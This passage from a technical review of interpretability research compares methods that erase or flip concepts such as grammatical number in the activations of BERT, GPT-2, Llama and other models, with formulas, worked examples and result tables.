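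In "The author that the teachers admire ___ happy", only "author" shows the subject's number. In "The author that admires the teachers ___ happy", the verb "admires" shows it as well. Hao and Linzen call such a word a *redundant cue*. Without redundant cues, editing the subject alone in any layer from 0 to 6 brought accuracy close to zero, just as the global edit did. With a redundant cue, editing the subject alone had no effect. The 57.5% is therefore probably a mixture of successful flips and complete failures, with few sentences in which BERT gave the singular and plural verbs similar probabilities.

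Editing both the subject and the embedded verb had no effect either. Hao and Linzen conclude that redundant cues cause BERT to spread the subject's number over additional positions.

An erasure experiment on the same version of BERT suggests another possible reason for this failure. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) used INLP to erase number from nouns and from verbs in Wikipedia sentences. Erasing the directions learned from nouns had almost no effect at the position of a hidden verb, and erasing those learned from verbs had almost no effect on nouns. Hao and Linzen learned their directions from subjects, so their edit may have left the grammatical number of "admires" unchanged.

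However, Lasri and colleagues found separate evidence that information about the subject's number spreads to other words. When they blocked the verb from attending directly to the subject, accuracy fell by about 10 points. When they blocked all words from attending to the subject, it fell by up to 40 points. Much of the information must therefore reach the verb through other words, which would explain why the global edit at layer 8 succeeded where the local one often failed.

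### From the subject to the verb

In layers 10 to 12, neither the global nor the local edit had any effect. Hao and Linzen suspected that they had the wrong directions, so they trained new probes on activations from the position of the main verb and edited the hidden verb along those directions. Accuracy fell to near zero, with 7.6% at layer 12. This suggests that BERT still uses a linear encoding of number in its last layers, but along different directions from the ones first edited.

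The erasure results from Lasri and colleagues closely match this. Erasing number from the subject reduced accuracy only up to layer 8, and erasing it at the verb's position reduced accuracy only after layer 9. The probes' directions for nouns and verbs were roughly opposite in the first six layers, perhaps because the ending "-s" marks plural nouns but singular verbs, and mostly perpendicular in later layers.

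BERT therefore stores the subject's number in different places at different layers. This information starts in the subject's word embedding, travels through the middle layers, partly by way of other words, and ends up at the verb in a different set of directions. An edit has to match the layer, the position and the directions.

This is also why a failed flip doesn't prove that BERT ignores a property, as Hao and Linzen caution. In the last three layers, INLP at first missed the encoding that BERT uses. Ravfogel and colleagues add that later layers are nonlinear and may transform an edited activation in ways that a linear analysis can't follow. So AlterRep's failure outside the middle layers doesn't prove that BERT ignores the property there.

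An edit can change a model's output even if the model doesn't normally use the edited feature for that task. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, used sparse autoencoders to look for features in Pythia-70M that control verb number. One feature strongly promoted plural verbs whenever they switched it on at the last word of sentences such as "The man that the dog sees". Without this intervention, the feature followed the number of "dog", so it could not be what the model uses to make the main verb agree with "man". This objection applies less to Hao and Linzen's directions, because they come from a difference between singular and plural subjects that the model produces by itself.

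### Two tests for side effects

Hao and Linzen tested whether flipping number disrupted BERT's other predictions. They edited the activations of all words other than nouns and verbs and measured BERT's perplexity on those words, which should not carry number. Perplexity is the number of equally likely words that would leave a model just as uncertain. Editing along the number directions did not change perplexity, while editing along eight random directions multiplied it by 52.8 on average.

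The random edit was as strong as those in the AlterRep control, which had hardly changed the choice between "is" and "are". The positions differed, but the difference in measures probably matters more. If an edit makes BERT favour an absurd third word, perplexity rises, but the ratio of "is" to "are" may stay the same. AlterRep's random control therefore rules out general damage as the cause of the agreement errors, but it doesn't show that the edited model still works normally.

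The perplexity test leaves out nouns and verbs, the words the edit is meant to change. A word like "the" may have coordinates close to zero in the number directions, so multiplying them by −4 barely moves its activation, while a noun's activation has to move a long way. The test therefore doesn't show whether "author" still means "author" after the edit.

### Why one flip worked so much better

The table compares the largest effects.

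| | AlterRep | Hao and Linzen |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Inside or outside a relative clause | Singular or plural subject |
| Directions | 8, from INLP | 8, from INLP |
| Coordinate after reversal | −4λ | −4λ |
| Edited position | Hidden verb | All words |
| Measure | Wrong verb's share of probability | Sentences where the wrong verb is more probable |
| Before the edit | 8% | 8.3% |
| After the edit | About 22% | 84.6% |

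Both experiments use the same number of directions and the same strength, so neither factor can explain the gap. Hao and Linzen took the smaller effects in earlier studies as a sign that linear encodings were only a small part of how those models represented the properties. That may be true for relative clauses, but the designs also differ in ways that favour the number experiment.

AlterRep edited only one position. When Hao and Linzen edited only one position at layer 8, their effect fell from 76 points to 34. The measures also differ, and the probability of the wrong verb can rise by 14 points without changing which verb BERT prefers.

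The rest of the sentence also conflicts more with the relative-clause edit than with the number edit. Reversing the number of every noun and verb produces another normal sentence, but moving the masked verb into "the officers love" doesn't, because that clause already has its verb. AlterRep doesn't change the activations of "officers" and "love", so the later layers receive one activation that places the masked verb inside the clause and several that suggest it is outside.

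Number directly determines the form of the verb, while the clause boundary only helps determine which noun the number should come from. Once the number has reached the verb's position, changing the boundary may no longer affect the verb. Lasri and colleagues place this transfer between layers 3 and 8, and AlterRep worked in layers 5 to 8. The overlap is consistent with this explanation, but neither experiment was designed to test it.

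### Larger models

Later work on relative clauses agrees with the partial transfer found with AlterRep. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) studied Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. The property they tested was whether an earlier phrase fills a gap later in the sentence, as "what" does in "I wonder what the lion ate". They trained one direction at a time so that swapping the activations' coordinates along it between paired sentences would change the model's continuation.

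Directions from one construction often worked in others, such as questions and clefts ("It was the gazelle that the lion ate"), and they worked clearly better there than in two control tasks. One control was subject–verb agreement, so the models seem to process gaps and number largely separately. Relative clauses were among the more isolated constructions, and directions from sentences with one clause transferred only weakly to sentences with two. These experiments did not repeat the inside-or-outside flip, so AlterRep's central result has less support from larger models than the number result.

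The support is strong for subject number. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) traces number in Gemma 2B to an attention head that writes it along one direction, and editing this direction can flip the predicted verb in English and Spanish. *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) tested a single direction in each of six models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-32B.

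Schiffman's method looks for a direction along which activations vary and which also influences the answer. Let the rows of H be centred activations at the last word, and the rows of J the gradients of a score that measures the model's preference for "are" and "were" over "is" and "was". The method decomposes the product

HJᵀ = UΣVᵀ

and takes the direction Hᵀu₁, where u₁ is the first column of U. For a binary property and a linear least-squares score, J contains only copies of the weights w = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀy, where y holds the labels. The direction is then proportional to HᵀHw = Hᵀy, which is the difference in means. In the real models the two directions were close, with a cosine of 0.92.

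The test prompts all contain an attractor, as in "The key to the cabinets". The scores below are the probability that a model leans more towards plural verbs after a random plural subject than after a random singular one. A perfect model scores 1, guessing scores 0.5 and complete reversal scores 0.

| Model | No edit | Keep only the direction | Erase it | Reflect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
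| GPT-2 Medium | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

Reflecting activations around the mean along one direction is enough here, whereas Hao and Linzen used eight directions and four times the distance. As with gender, the number of directions probably has more to do with INLP than with the model.

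Erasure should give 0.5 but gives 0.10 to 0.24, which is already most of the way to a flip, so the reflection adds less to the erasure than a comparison with 0.5 would suggest. The attractors are a likely reason for the low values. Once the subject's number is gone, an attractor such as "cabinets" is the main clue left, and it always favors the wrong verb. This would also explain why the models do better than normal when only the direction remains.

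The direction works best in late layers at the last word, as in BERT. In GPT-2 Large and Gemma-2, the best place was the end of the network, where reversing the subject's number is hard to distinguish from reversing the choice of verb. But the direction affects more than the four verbs used to define it. During free text generation, with the strength adjusted for each word, LLaMA-3.1 also produced "artificial intelligence have".

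Reflection assumes that singular and plural lie on opposite sides of a neutral point. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that models may instead mark the plural and treat the singular as the default. They swapped features of the word embeddings between paired sentences and measured how much of the difference in verb preference this reproduced. In sentences with a relative clause, swapping Gemma-2-2B's main plural feature reproduced 56% of the difference when it made a plural subject singular, but only 26% when it made a singular subject plural. For the strongest feature in Pythia-70M, the figures were 64% and 21%. The pattern was reversed in Llama-3.1-8B, at 46% and 69%.

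Both BERT experiments reflected features around zero. If a feature is 3 for plural words and 0 for singular ones, this leaves singular words unchanged, which is another reason to reflect around the midpoint instead.

Schiffman also studied a task with more steps, in which the same six models had to complete "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Reflecting a subspace of 7 to 21 dimensions at the last word reversed the choice of name almost completely, with scores of at most 0.015. Erasing the same subspace left scores between 0.80 and 1.00. Performance came close to chance, at 0.53 to 0.69 on new prompts, only when Schiffman also erased a second subspace at the repeated name. Presumably the models could recover the erased information from that position, whereas the reflection introduced a wrong signal strong enough to override it. Testing only erasure at the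 last word would have suggested that the subspace hardly matters.

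## Scoring erasure and flipping on the same grammatical property

Schiffman compared reflection with erasure by looking at the model's answers. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) looked mainly at the edited activations. They applied two erasures and four flips to subject number in BERT, then measured how fully each edit changed that property and how much it disturbed another one. The flips scored higher, and the researchers concluded that erasure may not be effective for finding out what a model uses. However, part of the difference in scores comes from how they define a successful erasure.

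### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

The scores depend on *validation probes*, which are ordinary probes not used to make the edit. A fair test needs these separate probes because an edit designed to defeat one probe will usually succeed against that probe. Canby and colleagues train the validation probes on unedited activations, using different sentences from those used to fit the edits. One probe predicts the target property, and another predicts a property that the edit should not change.

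A validation probe gives each value of a property a probability. The total variation distance measures how far apart two such lists of probabilities are:

δ(p, q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

*Completeness* compares the probe's probabilities after the edit, p, with those that a perfect edit would produce, p*:

flip: C = 1 − δ(p, p*), where p* gives the new value a probability of 1

erasure: C = 1 − k/(k − 1) · δ(p, p*), where p* gives all k values the same probability

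The extra factor, which is 2 for a binary property, makes the erasure score run from 0 to 1. Suppose the probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.83 after an edit to a singular activation. The edit's completeness is 0.83 as a flip and 1 − 2 × 0.33 = 0.34 as an erasure.

*Selectivity* compares the probabilities for the other property before and after the edit:

S = 1 − δ(p after, p before) / m

Here m is the largest possible shift from the starting probabilities. If these are 0.9 and 0.1 and the edit changes them to 0.7 and 0.3, the distance is 0.2, m is 0.9, and selectivity is 0.78.

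*Reliability* is the harmonic mean of the two scores, R = 2CS/(C + S), which stays close to the lower one. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity but almost no completeness, so its reliability is close to zero.

### Two erasures and four flips in BERT

The test used Wikipedia sentences similar to "The boy with the keys ___ the door", where BERT should prefer "locks" to "lock". The edits targeted the grammatical number of the subject, "boy". They were meant to leave unchanged the number of the noun just before the gap, "keys", if that noun belonged to a prepositional phrase. Only about one in six of the 305,000 test sentences had such a noun, so selectivity depends on those sentences. Each edit changed only the activation at the gap.

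The two properties are correlated in real text. The noun before the gap was plural in roughly 14% of cases with a singular subject and 29% with a plural one. Canby and colleagues removed this correlation from the validation probes' training data, so that neither probe could use one noun's number to guess the other's. They left it in the data for fitting the edits, because people who use these methods often can't remove it.

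In the last layer, the validation probes identified the subject's number with 99.4% accuracy and the other noun's with 88.4%. The table shows each method at the strength that gave it the highest reliability in that layer.

| Method | Kind of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear flip | 1.000 | 0.716 | 0.835 |
| FGSM | Gradient-based flip | 0.892 | 0.399 | 0.552 |
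| AutoAttack | Gradient-based flip | 0.843 | 0.369 | 0.514 |
| PGD | Gradient-based flip | 0.734 | 0.390 | 0.509 |
| INLP | Linear erasure | 0.331 | 0.779 | 0.464 |
| R-LACE | Linear erasure | 0.296 | 0.778 | 0.429 |

With one more decimal place, the reliability of AlterRep and INLP works out as follows:

AlterRep: 2 × 1.0000 × 0.7162 / (1.0000 + 0.7162) = 0.835

INLP: 2 × 0.3308 × 0.7792 / (0.3308 + 0.7792) = 0.464

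These two methods use the same classifiers, so the gap in their scores comes from whether they delete the coordinates or choose their signs. The gap is entirely in completeness, since INLP has better selectivity.

Canby and colleagues tried removing up to 40 directions, but neither erasure method ever reached high completeness. R-LACE was most reliable when it removed 33 directions, although it had hidden gender from a linear probe by removing only one.

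### Flips that follow a probe's gradient

FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack come from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer. A *gradient-based flip* makes such a change to an activation. The experimenter first trains a small neural network as a probe for subject number. With the probe fixed, the experimenter then calculates how its loss for the desired value would change if each coordinate of the activation moved slightly. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

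h′ = h − ε · sign(∇ₕL)

L is the probe's loss for the desired value, and ε is the size of the step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes 40 smaller steps, moving any coordinate that gets further than ε from its original value back to that limit. AutoAttack combines several attacks, including one based on random search.

A gradient-based flip can move each activation in a different direction, so it also works when a curved boundary separates singular from plural.

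This flexibility makes the method less selective. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so it moves almost all of BERT's 768 coordinates by the full ε, even those that have little to do with number. At the best setting, ε = 0.112, the activation moves a total of about 0.112 × √768 = 3.1. AlterRep, by contrast, changes nothing outside its chosen subspace. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) also warns that attacks on arbitrary probes have fewer theoretical guarantees against collateral damage.

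Even so, the gradient-based flips were the most reliable edits in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. Across all layers, PGD and FGSM in layer 4 best balanced completeness and selectivity. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode number nonlinearly in earlier layers. Activations there still pass through many nonlinear steps, while the last layer has to separate the possible outputs in a simple way.

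Hao and Linzen's results give reason for caution about this explanation, because their linear reflection reversed BERT's choice between singular and plural verbs even in the earliest layers when they edited the subject. AlterRep may do worse at the gap because much of the information about number has not yet reached that position, although validation probes could already predict number there with at least 89.7% accuracy in every layer.

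It is also unclear whether the gradient-based flips in layers 1 to 9 would change the verbs BERT predicts, because Canby and colleagues checked the output only after edits to the last layer. Adversarial changes made against one classifier often cause errors in others trained on similar data, so an edit could change the validation probe's prediction without changing the information BERT uses. The methods ranked in the same order with linear validation probes, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

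Later results show that the ranking of the flips depends on the model. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) applied the same three scores to the last layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M, using sentences from the same collection. AlterRep had higher reliability than FGSM in Llama (0.774 against 0.424) but lower reliability in Pythia (0.488 against 0.610). In Pythia, AlterRep scored higher on completeness (0.995 against 0.439) but much lower on selectivity (0.323 against 0.996).

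Their own method, HDMI, scored higher than both, with 0.872 and 0.892. It doesn't use a probe to make the edit. Instead, it raises the difference between the model's scores for two words, such as "are" and "is". In the last layer, this amounts to

h′ = h + s(w_are − w_is)

where the two vectors are the output weights for the words and s is the strength. Lowering the score of the original word is important. When Khorasani and colleagues only raised the score of the new word, completeness in Llama fell from 0.941 to 0.741. Since the output vectors for two forms of a verb probably have much in common, a push towards one can raise both scores.

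HDMI works well for changing a verb, but it is a poor test of whether the model uses subject number. It pushes the activation directly towards the chosen word, which would work however the model normally selects its verbs. Khorasani and colleagues did not test erasure, so the comparison between erasing and flipping still depends on the results from BERT.

### Why erasure scores so low

A flip can succeed by moving an activation any sufficient distance past the boundary, but an erasure has to move it close to the boundary. Suppose a validation probe gives a singular activation a score of 5, which corresponds to a 99% probability of "singular". A flip that moves the score anywhere below −3 has a completeness above 0.95. An erasure that reduces the score by about two thirds, to 1.6, still leaves an 83% probability of "singular", so its completeness is only 0.34. INLP's completeness of 0.331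 also corresponds to an average probability of 83% for the more likely value.

Some of that remaining signal is probably real information. INLP and R-LACE erase linear traces of number, but the main validation probes were small neural networks, which can also detect nonlinear traces. Both methods had higher completeness when the validation probes were linear. AlterRep also leaves the nonlinear traces in place, yet it scores 1.000, presumably because the strong wrong signal it adds outweighs them. A flip can therefore score 1.000 without removing every trace of the old value.

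The formula also penalises certainty, even when the probe's answer is uninformative. If an erasure makes the probe give "singular" a probability of 90% for every activation, the probe can no longer tell singular subjects from plural ones. Yet completeness is only 0.2, because the formula gives a full score only when the probability is 50%.

Canby and colleagues chose this target because, they argue, a model with no evidence about number should not favour either value, and nobody retrains the model after the edit. If the aim were to hide number from newly trained probes, they would use the actual proportions of singular and plural subjects instead. But the validation probes learned from data in which about 70% of subjects were singular. If a probe fell back on that proportion, even a perfect erasure would have a completeness of only 0.60.

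The choice of erasure methods also affects the scores. INLP and R-LACE set the deleted coordinates to zero, which may be far from neutral. Canby and colleagues did not test LEACE or mean projection, which Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found to be more targeted than INLP. LEACE might not score highly, though, because 70% of the subjects are singular. The overall average that it uses as its neutral point therefore leans towards the singular, so it too might leave the probe favouring "singular".

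Canby and colleagues suspect a more basic problem with erasure. Flipping the grammatical number of "boy" corresponds to writing "boys" instead, but they say that no English noun has a null number, so no sentence would produce the activation that erasure is supposed to create. The validation probes were not trained on such activations, so their outputs may reflect the unfamiliar input more than any remaining information about number.

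If so, the low score is partly a fault of the measurement. But BERT's later layers did not receive such activations during training either, so the problem also affects experiments that measure the model's output. Some English nouns, such as "sheep", have the same form in the singular and plural. Activations from "The sheep ___" could show how BERT represents undecided number, and whether erased activations resemble it.

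The problem should be smaller if a property can be absent. *LIBERTy (2026)*, a benchmark for explanations of language models' predictions, applies LEACE only to a disease-detection dataset, where a patient may not have a symptom. Even there, LEACE leaves the activation between those for having the symptom and not having it, where it may not match any patient's.

A flip can create unnatural activations as well. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show this with a geometric example. Suppose all natural activations of one class lie within a circle of radius r around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the circle. Only a box aligned with the axes contains the result of every such swap. They also measured three common kinds of edit in real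 models, including adding a difference in means, and all three moved activations away from their natural distribution.

They use a toy network to show how this can mislead an experimenter. One of its units computes x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄ and is active only if the result is positive, which never happens for natural activations of class A or B. The activation (0, 0, 1, 0) belongs to class B. Adding the difference in means, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), turns it into (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which the network classifies as A. The flip appears to work only because it switches on the normally inactive unit, so it doesn't show how the network recognises a real A.

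Grant and colleagues add that an unnatural activation can be harmless, for example if it differs from natural ones only in ways that later layers ignore. Still, even when a word has a natural counterpart in the text, flipping the property may not produce an activation close to the counterpart's. An activation edited to make "boy" plural may be quite different from the one for "boys".

The advantage of flips seems clearer in BERT's output. Before any edit, BERT ranked the correct verb above the incorrect one in 98.6% of the test sentences. AlterRep lowered this by nearly 100 percentage points at most of the strengths tested, an almost complete reversal. The gradient-based flips matched this only with a larger ε than the one that gave the highest reliability. More reliable edits generally changed accuracy more, which Canby and colleagues take as support for their scores.

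That pattern is partly built into the comparison. A perfect flip should bring accuracy down to about 0% and a perfect erasure only to about 50%, so an erasure that worked exactly as intended would look half as effective. The test also covers only one small model from 2018, one target property and one property to be spared, and it doesn't measure whether the edits changed the verb's meaning.

### Scoring a subspace by the words the model predicts

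Guerner and colleagues measure which words the model predicts instead of using validation probes. Before measuring, they combine the part of an activation inside the property's subspace with the outside part of an activation from a different text, so that neither part contains clues about the other. If "walk" appears only in plural contexts, for example, its outside part is now combined with number coordinates from all kinds of texts. The word's correlation with the plural counts as remaining information about number only if the model still uses it to choose the verb's form.

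They define four criteria for a good subspace:

- *Erasure*: the outside part alone does not determine the number of the next word.
- *Encapsulation*: the inside part alone determines that number as well as the whole activation does.
- *Stability*: if the number is already known, the outside part alone predicts the word as well as the whole activation does.
- *Containment*: if the number is already known, the inside part alone does not help to predict which word comes next.

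The scores use mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Erasure, for instance, is

1 − (information about number in the outside part) / (information about number in the whole activation)

The other three are similar ratios, and 1 is the ideal score for each.

Guerner and colleagues used LEACE to find a one-dimensional subspace for verb number in two English models and another for adjective gender in a French version of GPT-2.

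| Criterion | Number, GPT-2 Large | Number, Llama 2 | Gender, French GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Encapsulation | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Stability | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Containment | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.93 |

(Stability can exceed 1 because the top of the ratio comes from recombined activations and the bottom from natural ones.)

For number, removing the direction LEACE found left the choice of word almost intact, but about a quarter of the information about number remained in the rest of the activation. The direction alone provided only about half as much information about number as the whole activation. Guerner and colleagues could not tell whether LEACE had found a slightly wrong direction or the models encode some of the information nonlinearly.

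Their kind of erasure also avoids the problem of null number. It keeps the outside part of the activation and takes the inside part from a random text, so each new activation has a definite number unrelated to that of the original subject. A validation probe might be almost certain about the number in every new activation, so the completeness formula for erasure would give a score near 0 even if no information about the original number remained.

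After this erasure, accuracy fell mainly for plural verbs, which are less common, probably because most of the random inside parts came from singular contexts. So this erasure also did not make the models guess evenly between singular and plural.

When Guerner and colleagues instead took the inside parts from texts with the desired number, both English models gave the desired verb form the higher probability almost as often as they had chosen the correct form without an edit. One dimension was therefore enough to control the verb's number, even though it contained only about half of the information.

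The same edit failed for French gender. After the flip, the model chose the desired form less often than it had chosen the correct form after erasure, and erasure had hardly reduced its accuracy. The direction contained too little of the information the model uses to choose an adjective's gender. The high stability and containment scores suggest that damage to other information did not cause the failure.

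Guerner and colleagues attribute the weaker French results to the model, which is smaller than the English ones and was trained on less data. Smaller English versions of GPT-2 had also done worse on number. Another possible reason is that most French nouns have a fixed gender, whereas most English nouns can be singular or plural. "Table" is always feminine in French, so a model can predict the adjective's form from the noun itself, without a separate gender signal.

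The researchers also compared erasing with setting a value on CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews that people rewrote to change one aspect, such as food quality. They tested whether editing a classifier's activations would change its star rating in the same way as rewriting the review. They measured the disagreement in direction between the two changes, where 0 means perfect agreement and 1 means no relation. On the five-star scale, setting the value along LEACE's directions reduced the disagreement from 0.77 to 0.58 in BERT and from 0.83 to 0.59 in RoBERTa, a closely related model.

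This evidence for flips doesn't rely on a validation probe, but the comparison favors flips by design, because the rewritten reviews also replace one value with another. The advantage also depends on finding a suitable subspace. With INLP's directions, setting the value instead of erasing it reduced the disagreement only from 0.60 to 0.54 in BERT and from 0.59 to 0.56 in RoBERTa. In GPT-2, the disagreement was close to 1 with either method.

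## The smallest affine edit that flips a concept

In the restaurant reviews, Guerner and colleagues set values along directions that LEACE had found. But LEACE makes the smallest change that erases a concept, and the smallest change that flips one could be a different edit. Gaintseva and colleagues found the smallest flip among *affine* edits, which multiply an activation by a matrix and add a fixed vector. This flip subtracts LEACE's projection twice.

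### Erasing and flipping as one problem

Let X be an activation and Z a label that is 1 for one value of the property and 0 for the other. Both edits minimise the average squared distance E‖AX + b − X‖², under different conditions:

erasure (LEACE): Cov(AX + b, Z) = 0

flip (LEACE-Switch): Cov(AX + b, Z) = −Cov(X, Z)

If a coordinate is higher for plural subjects than for singular ones, the second condition requires it to be lower by the same amount after the edit. The solutions are

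erasure: h′ = h − M(h − c)

flip: h′ = h − 2M(h − c)

Here c is the average of all activations and M is LEACE's projection. For a binary property, M = ΔμΔμᵀΣ⁻¹ / (ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ), where Δμ is the difference in means and Σ is the covariance matrix of all activations.

Gaintseva and colleagues prove this with Lagrange multipliers, but a shorter argument works. Both edits can be written as subtracting B(h − c) from the activation h. An erasure has to subtract the activation's whole covariance with the label, and a flip has to subtract it twice, so B erases exactly when 2B flips. Doubling B also quadruples the squared distance between each original activation and its edited version, so doubling B for the smallest erasure gives the smallest flip.

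The smallest edit stays the same even if we weight some coordinates more than others when measuring distance. *LEACE* proves this for erasure, and the doubling argument extends it to the flip.

Adding a constant to every activation doesn't change a covariance, so the condition for a flip doesn't determine the offset b. Minimising the distance sets b so that the overall average stays where it was. In the earlier example, with nine singular sentences for every plural one, the flip therefore leaves singular subjects looking singular and moves the plural average from 10 to 17.2, past the singular average of 14. The covariance changes sign as required, but the edit swaps the two averages only if both values are equally common.

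Ordinary projection and reflection are special cases. If the activations average zero and vary equally and independently in all directions, Σ is the identity matrix and M is ssᵀ, where s is the unit vector along Δμ. The erasing edit is then the projection h − (s · h)s, and the flipping edit is the reflection h − 2(s · h)s. Real activations have strongly correlated coordinates, so the ordinary edits only approximate the optimal ones.

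### Why correlated coordinates matter

Suppose that both values are equally common, the overall average is zero, the difference in means is (1, 0) and the covariance matrix is

Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 1]], so Σ⁻¹ = [[1, −1], [−1, 2]]

Then Σ⁻¹Δμ = (1, −1) and M = [[1, −1], [0, 0]]. For the activation (3, 1), the part to subtract is (2, 0).

| | Orthogonal edit | Optimal edit |
|---|---|---|
| Erase | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
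| Flip | (−3, 1) | (−1, 1) |

The second coordinate has the same average for both values of the property, so we can't learn anything about the property from it alone. But we can use it to predict the first coordinate. When the second is 1, the best linear guess for the first is also 1. The first coordinate is actually 3, so only the remaining 2 can count as evidence about the property. LEACE removes that 2, which leaves 1, and LEACE-Switch reverses its sign, which gives 1 − 2 = −1.

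The ordinary reflection reverses all 3. This makes the correlation between the two coordinates negative across the dataset, though the later layers learned from activations in which it was positive. LEACE-Switch leaves the whole covariance matrix unchanged and moves activations by an average squared distance of 4, compared with 8 for the reflection.

An example in *LEACE* makes the difference clearer. The first coordinate and the label are independent and each is 1 or −1, and the second coordinate is their sum. The activation (1, 2) has the label 1, so its counterpart with the label −1 is (1, 0). LEACE-Switch produces this point and is also right for the other three possible activations. A reflection turns (1, 2) into (1, −2), which never occurs in the data, and leaves (1, 0) unchanged.

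The optimal edits can make an unusual activation longer, while orthogonal edits around zero never do. For example, with the first covariance matrix, LEACE-Switch turns (0, 1) into (2, 1). When the LEACE researchers first erased part of speech at every layer, activations in some models grew until the computation broke down. They solved this by mixing in some of the orthogonal projection. The mixed edit still erases the concept but moves the activations further than the optimal one.

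### When a symmetric flip is the wrong edit

LEACE-Switch always flips a concept in both directions. That is fine for grammatical number, but an edit that makes toxic text harmless would also make harmless text toxic. The method also requires every text to have one of the two values. Most texts are about neither horses nor motorcycles, for example, so reversing a single label for the whole dataset makes no sense for that pair.

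MidSteer, the more general method that Gaintseva and colleagues propose, uses one label for the source concept, Z₁, and another for the target, Z₂. It minimises the same distance under the condition

Cov(AX + b, Z₁) = Cov(X, Z₂)

After the edit, activations should vary with the "horse" label as they previously varied with the "motorcycle" label. Write k₁ and k₂ for the original covariances with the two labels. If the edit subtracts B(h − c), the condition is Bk₁ = k₁ − k₂. Each row r of B has to satisfy one part of this equation, and it adds rᵀΣr to the average squared distance. Minimising that sum makes every row a multiple of v = Σ⁻¹k₁, which gives

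h′ = h + [v · (h − c) / v · k₁] (k₂ − k₁)

The fraction measures how strongly the activation expresses the source concept, and the edit moves the activation from source to target in proportion.

For example, suppose the overall average is zero, Σ is the identity matrix, and horses and motorcycles are equally common, with averages of (1, 0) and (0, 1). The formula reduces to h′ = h + h₁(−1, 1), where h₁ is the first coordinate. The average horse moves to (0, 1), and the average motorcycle stays at (0, 1) because its first coordinate is zero. By contrast, a reflection along the difference between the two averages swaps the coordinates, so it turns horses into motorcycles and vice versa.

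The edit leaves motorcycles unchanged only because they score zero for "horse"; the condition doesn't guarantee it. A cow might score 0.4 for "horse" and 0 for "motorcycle". At normal strength, the edit moves it from (0.4, 0) to (0, 0.4). At three times that strength, the edit moves the cow to (−0.8, 1.2), which is further along the motorcycle axis than the average motorcycle.

Concept frequencies also matter, because covariances depend on them. If the data contained twice as many horses as motorcycles, the edit would move the average horse only to the midpoint between the overall average and the motorcycle average. Gaintseva and colleagues used 1,000 prompts for each concept.

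If the target label is constant, k₂ is zero and MidSteer becomes LEACE. If the two concepts cover all the data, k₂ = −k₁ and MidSteer becomes LEACE-Switch. In that case, it can't make plural subjects singular without also making singular ones plural. Any affine edit that moves the plural average to the singular average and keeps the singular average in place makes the two averages equal. Such an edit is a linear erasure whose neutral point is the target value, much like setting the coordinate to a chosen value.

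### Horses, motorcycles and toxic text

Gaintseva and colleagues tested the edits on SDXL, an image generator, using 80 prompts such as "a photo of a horse" and ten images per prompt. The table gives a score for how well the images match each word. Scores around 50 mean the object is essentially absent.

| Edit | Horse prompts: horse | Horse prompts: motorcycle | Motorcycle prompts: horse | Motorcycle prompts: motorcycle |
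|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 49.1 | 51.8 | 70.7 |
| Reflection | 52.1 | 69.5 | 68.3 | 52.9 |
| LEACE-Switch | 51.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 | 53.3 |
| MidSteer | 51.2 | 68.7 | 51.9 | 70.7 |

All three edits replaced horses with motorcycles, but only MidSteer preserved existing motorcycles. LEACE-Switch and MidSteer also changed pictures of cows less than reflection did, with image distances of 25.2 and 23.9, compared with 42.7. Allowing for correlations seems to help preserve unrelated objects, while the one-way condition protects the target. But tripling MidSteer's strength turned cows into motorcycles too, lowering the cow score for cow prompts from 72.7 to 51.0 and raising the motorcycle score from 41.5 to 66.7.

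The theory predicted the right strength less well in language models. In Llama-2-7B-chat, MidSteer at strength 1, which should switch the concept completely, had almost no effect. GPT-4o-mini rated the answers to horse prompts 9.7 out of 10 for relevance to horses, compared with 9.8 without an edit. At strength 3, answers to horse prompts scored 0.1 for horses and 9.5 for motorcycles, while answers to motorcycle prompts still scored 9.8 for motorcycles. Strength 1 may have had so little effect because the edit changed only the outputs of the attention layers, and information about the word "horse" can also pass from layer to layer without going through attention.

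Higher strengths had side effects here too. When MidSteer turned dogs into cats at strength 5, answers to wolf prompts scored 6.3 for wolves and 3.9 for cats. LEACE-Switch at the same strength kept those scores at 9.2 and 0.1, but it was much worse at turning dogs into cats. MidSteer at strength 3 was a better compromise, scoring 9.2 for cats on dog prompts and 9.2 for wolves on wolf prompts.

The most practical test was an attempt to replace toxicity with helpfulness in Llama-2-7B-chat. A classifier rated the toxicity of the model's continuations of toxic prompts, and a separate model rated helpfulness.

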